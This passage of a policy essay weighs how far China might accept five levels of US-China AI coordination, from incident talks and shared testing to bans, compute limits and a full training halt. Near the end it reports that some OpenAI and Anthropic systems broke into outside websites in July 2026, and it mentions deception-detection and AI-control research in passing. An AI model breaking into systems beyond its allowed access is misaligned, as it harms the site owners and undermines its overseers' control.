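Chinese analysts understand what a joint pause would require. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a useful pause would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop together. Researchers at Fudan University accurately summarised this as a synchronised suspension that depends on verification and requires both the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the same idea an extremely complex form of arms control. Delay makes it more complex, because more chips spread to more places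 each year.

Less ambitious limits would need less inspection. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, suggests that China and the United States cap the electrical capacity of new data centres. Each side could check much of the other's compliance from satellite images, without seeing any code. But Chinese chips generally do less work for the same electricity, so an equal cap would give American companies more computing power. Beijing would therefore want either a higher cap or better chips.

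### How far up the five levels China might go

China has already agreed in principle to level 1, which consists of talks and incident notification. It would need little more than equal treatment and a definition of an incident that doesn't force it to reveal secrets. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argues that the leaders don't need a formal agreement yet. They only have to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would create political space for unofficial contacts. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe discussing loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and people from industry on a visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They brought a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs of a crisis, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They had hoped to find one, so their optimism needs some discounting.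 Still, a shared list of warning signs would be a realistic next step, and it would give the two countries something to report through the new incident channel.

Level 2, shared testing, is partly feasible. The two countries could exchange methods for detecting deception, or publish their research on controlling AI. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the results into open models that Americans also use. Helen Toner of Georgetown University suggests showing Chinese officials what happened in the Hugging Face incident. That would require little of Washington, and it would respond to Huawei's chairman, who has complained that Chinese companies cannot yet feel the risks.

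Beijing is unlikely to share full test results, since they would reveal weaknesses and weapons capabilities. It is also unlikely to let American evaluators work inside DeepSeek or Moonshot, as Amodei's first step would require of every frontier company. It could instead place staff from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT in those companies and exchange summaries with their American counterparts. Washington would have to trust testers who answer to the Chinese state, so the two sides would need some way to repeat each other's tests. American testers could repeat tests on Chinese models released with open weights. American companies would have to offer something comparable, such as supervised access to a closed model.

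Beijing could accept some level 3 bans. It has already accepted human control over nuclear launch decisions, so a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision itself would add little. A rule against releasing models that help novices make pathogens would be more valuable. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and Chinese scholars have already proposed rules of this kind. Beijing would probably insist on three terms: the rule must also bind closed American models, Chinese bodies must do the testing in China, and a breach must not become an excuse for new trade sanctions. Guo's failure to answer the question about biological weapons suggests that the position was not yet authorised. A general ban on open-weight models would fail because it would hurt Chinese companies most.

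A level 4 limit on pace or scale looks unlikely on the terms that Americans have offered so far. China would have the most reason to consider a ceiling if it applied to both countries, came with some relief from chip controls, and let either side resume if the other cheated. China would also want American companies to be bound by law before it acted. Trump and his treasury secretary have both ruled out slowing down, so neither government is likely to test the other's willingness soon. The two governments could start by reporting very large training runs to each other, without limiting them. Reporting would be much less of a burden than a cap, and each side would learn whether the other told the truth.

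China's leaders would have to change their beliefs before accepting a general halt at level 5. A serious accident might change them, especially if it had many victims and its cause was certain. Beijing could impose a halt more easily than Washington, but would do so only if it expected American developers to stop too.

A short halt after a specific accident is easier to imagine than MIRI's halt of several decades. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic suspended training of new models after some of their systems broke into outside websites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Two governments could agree to halt training in the same way whenever a model crossed a threshold they had defined in advance. They would also have to agree beforehand which safeguards would end the halt and who would check them, because otherwise each would fear that the other would restart first.
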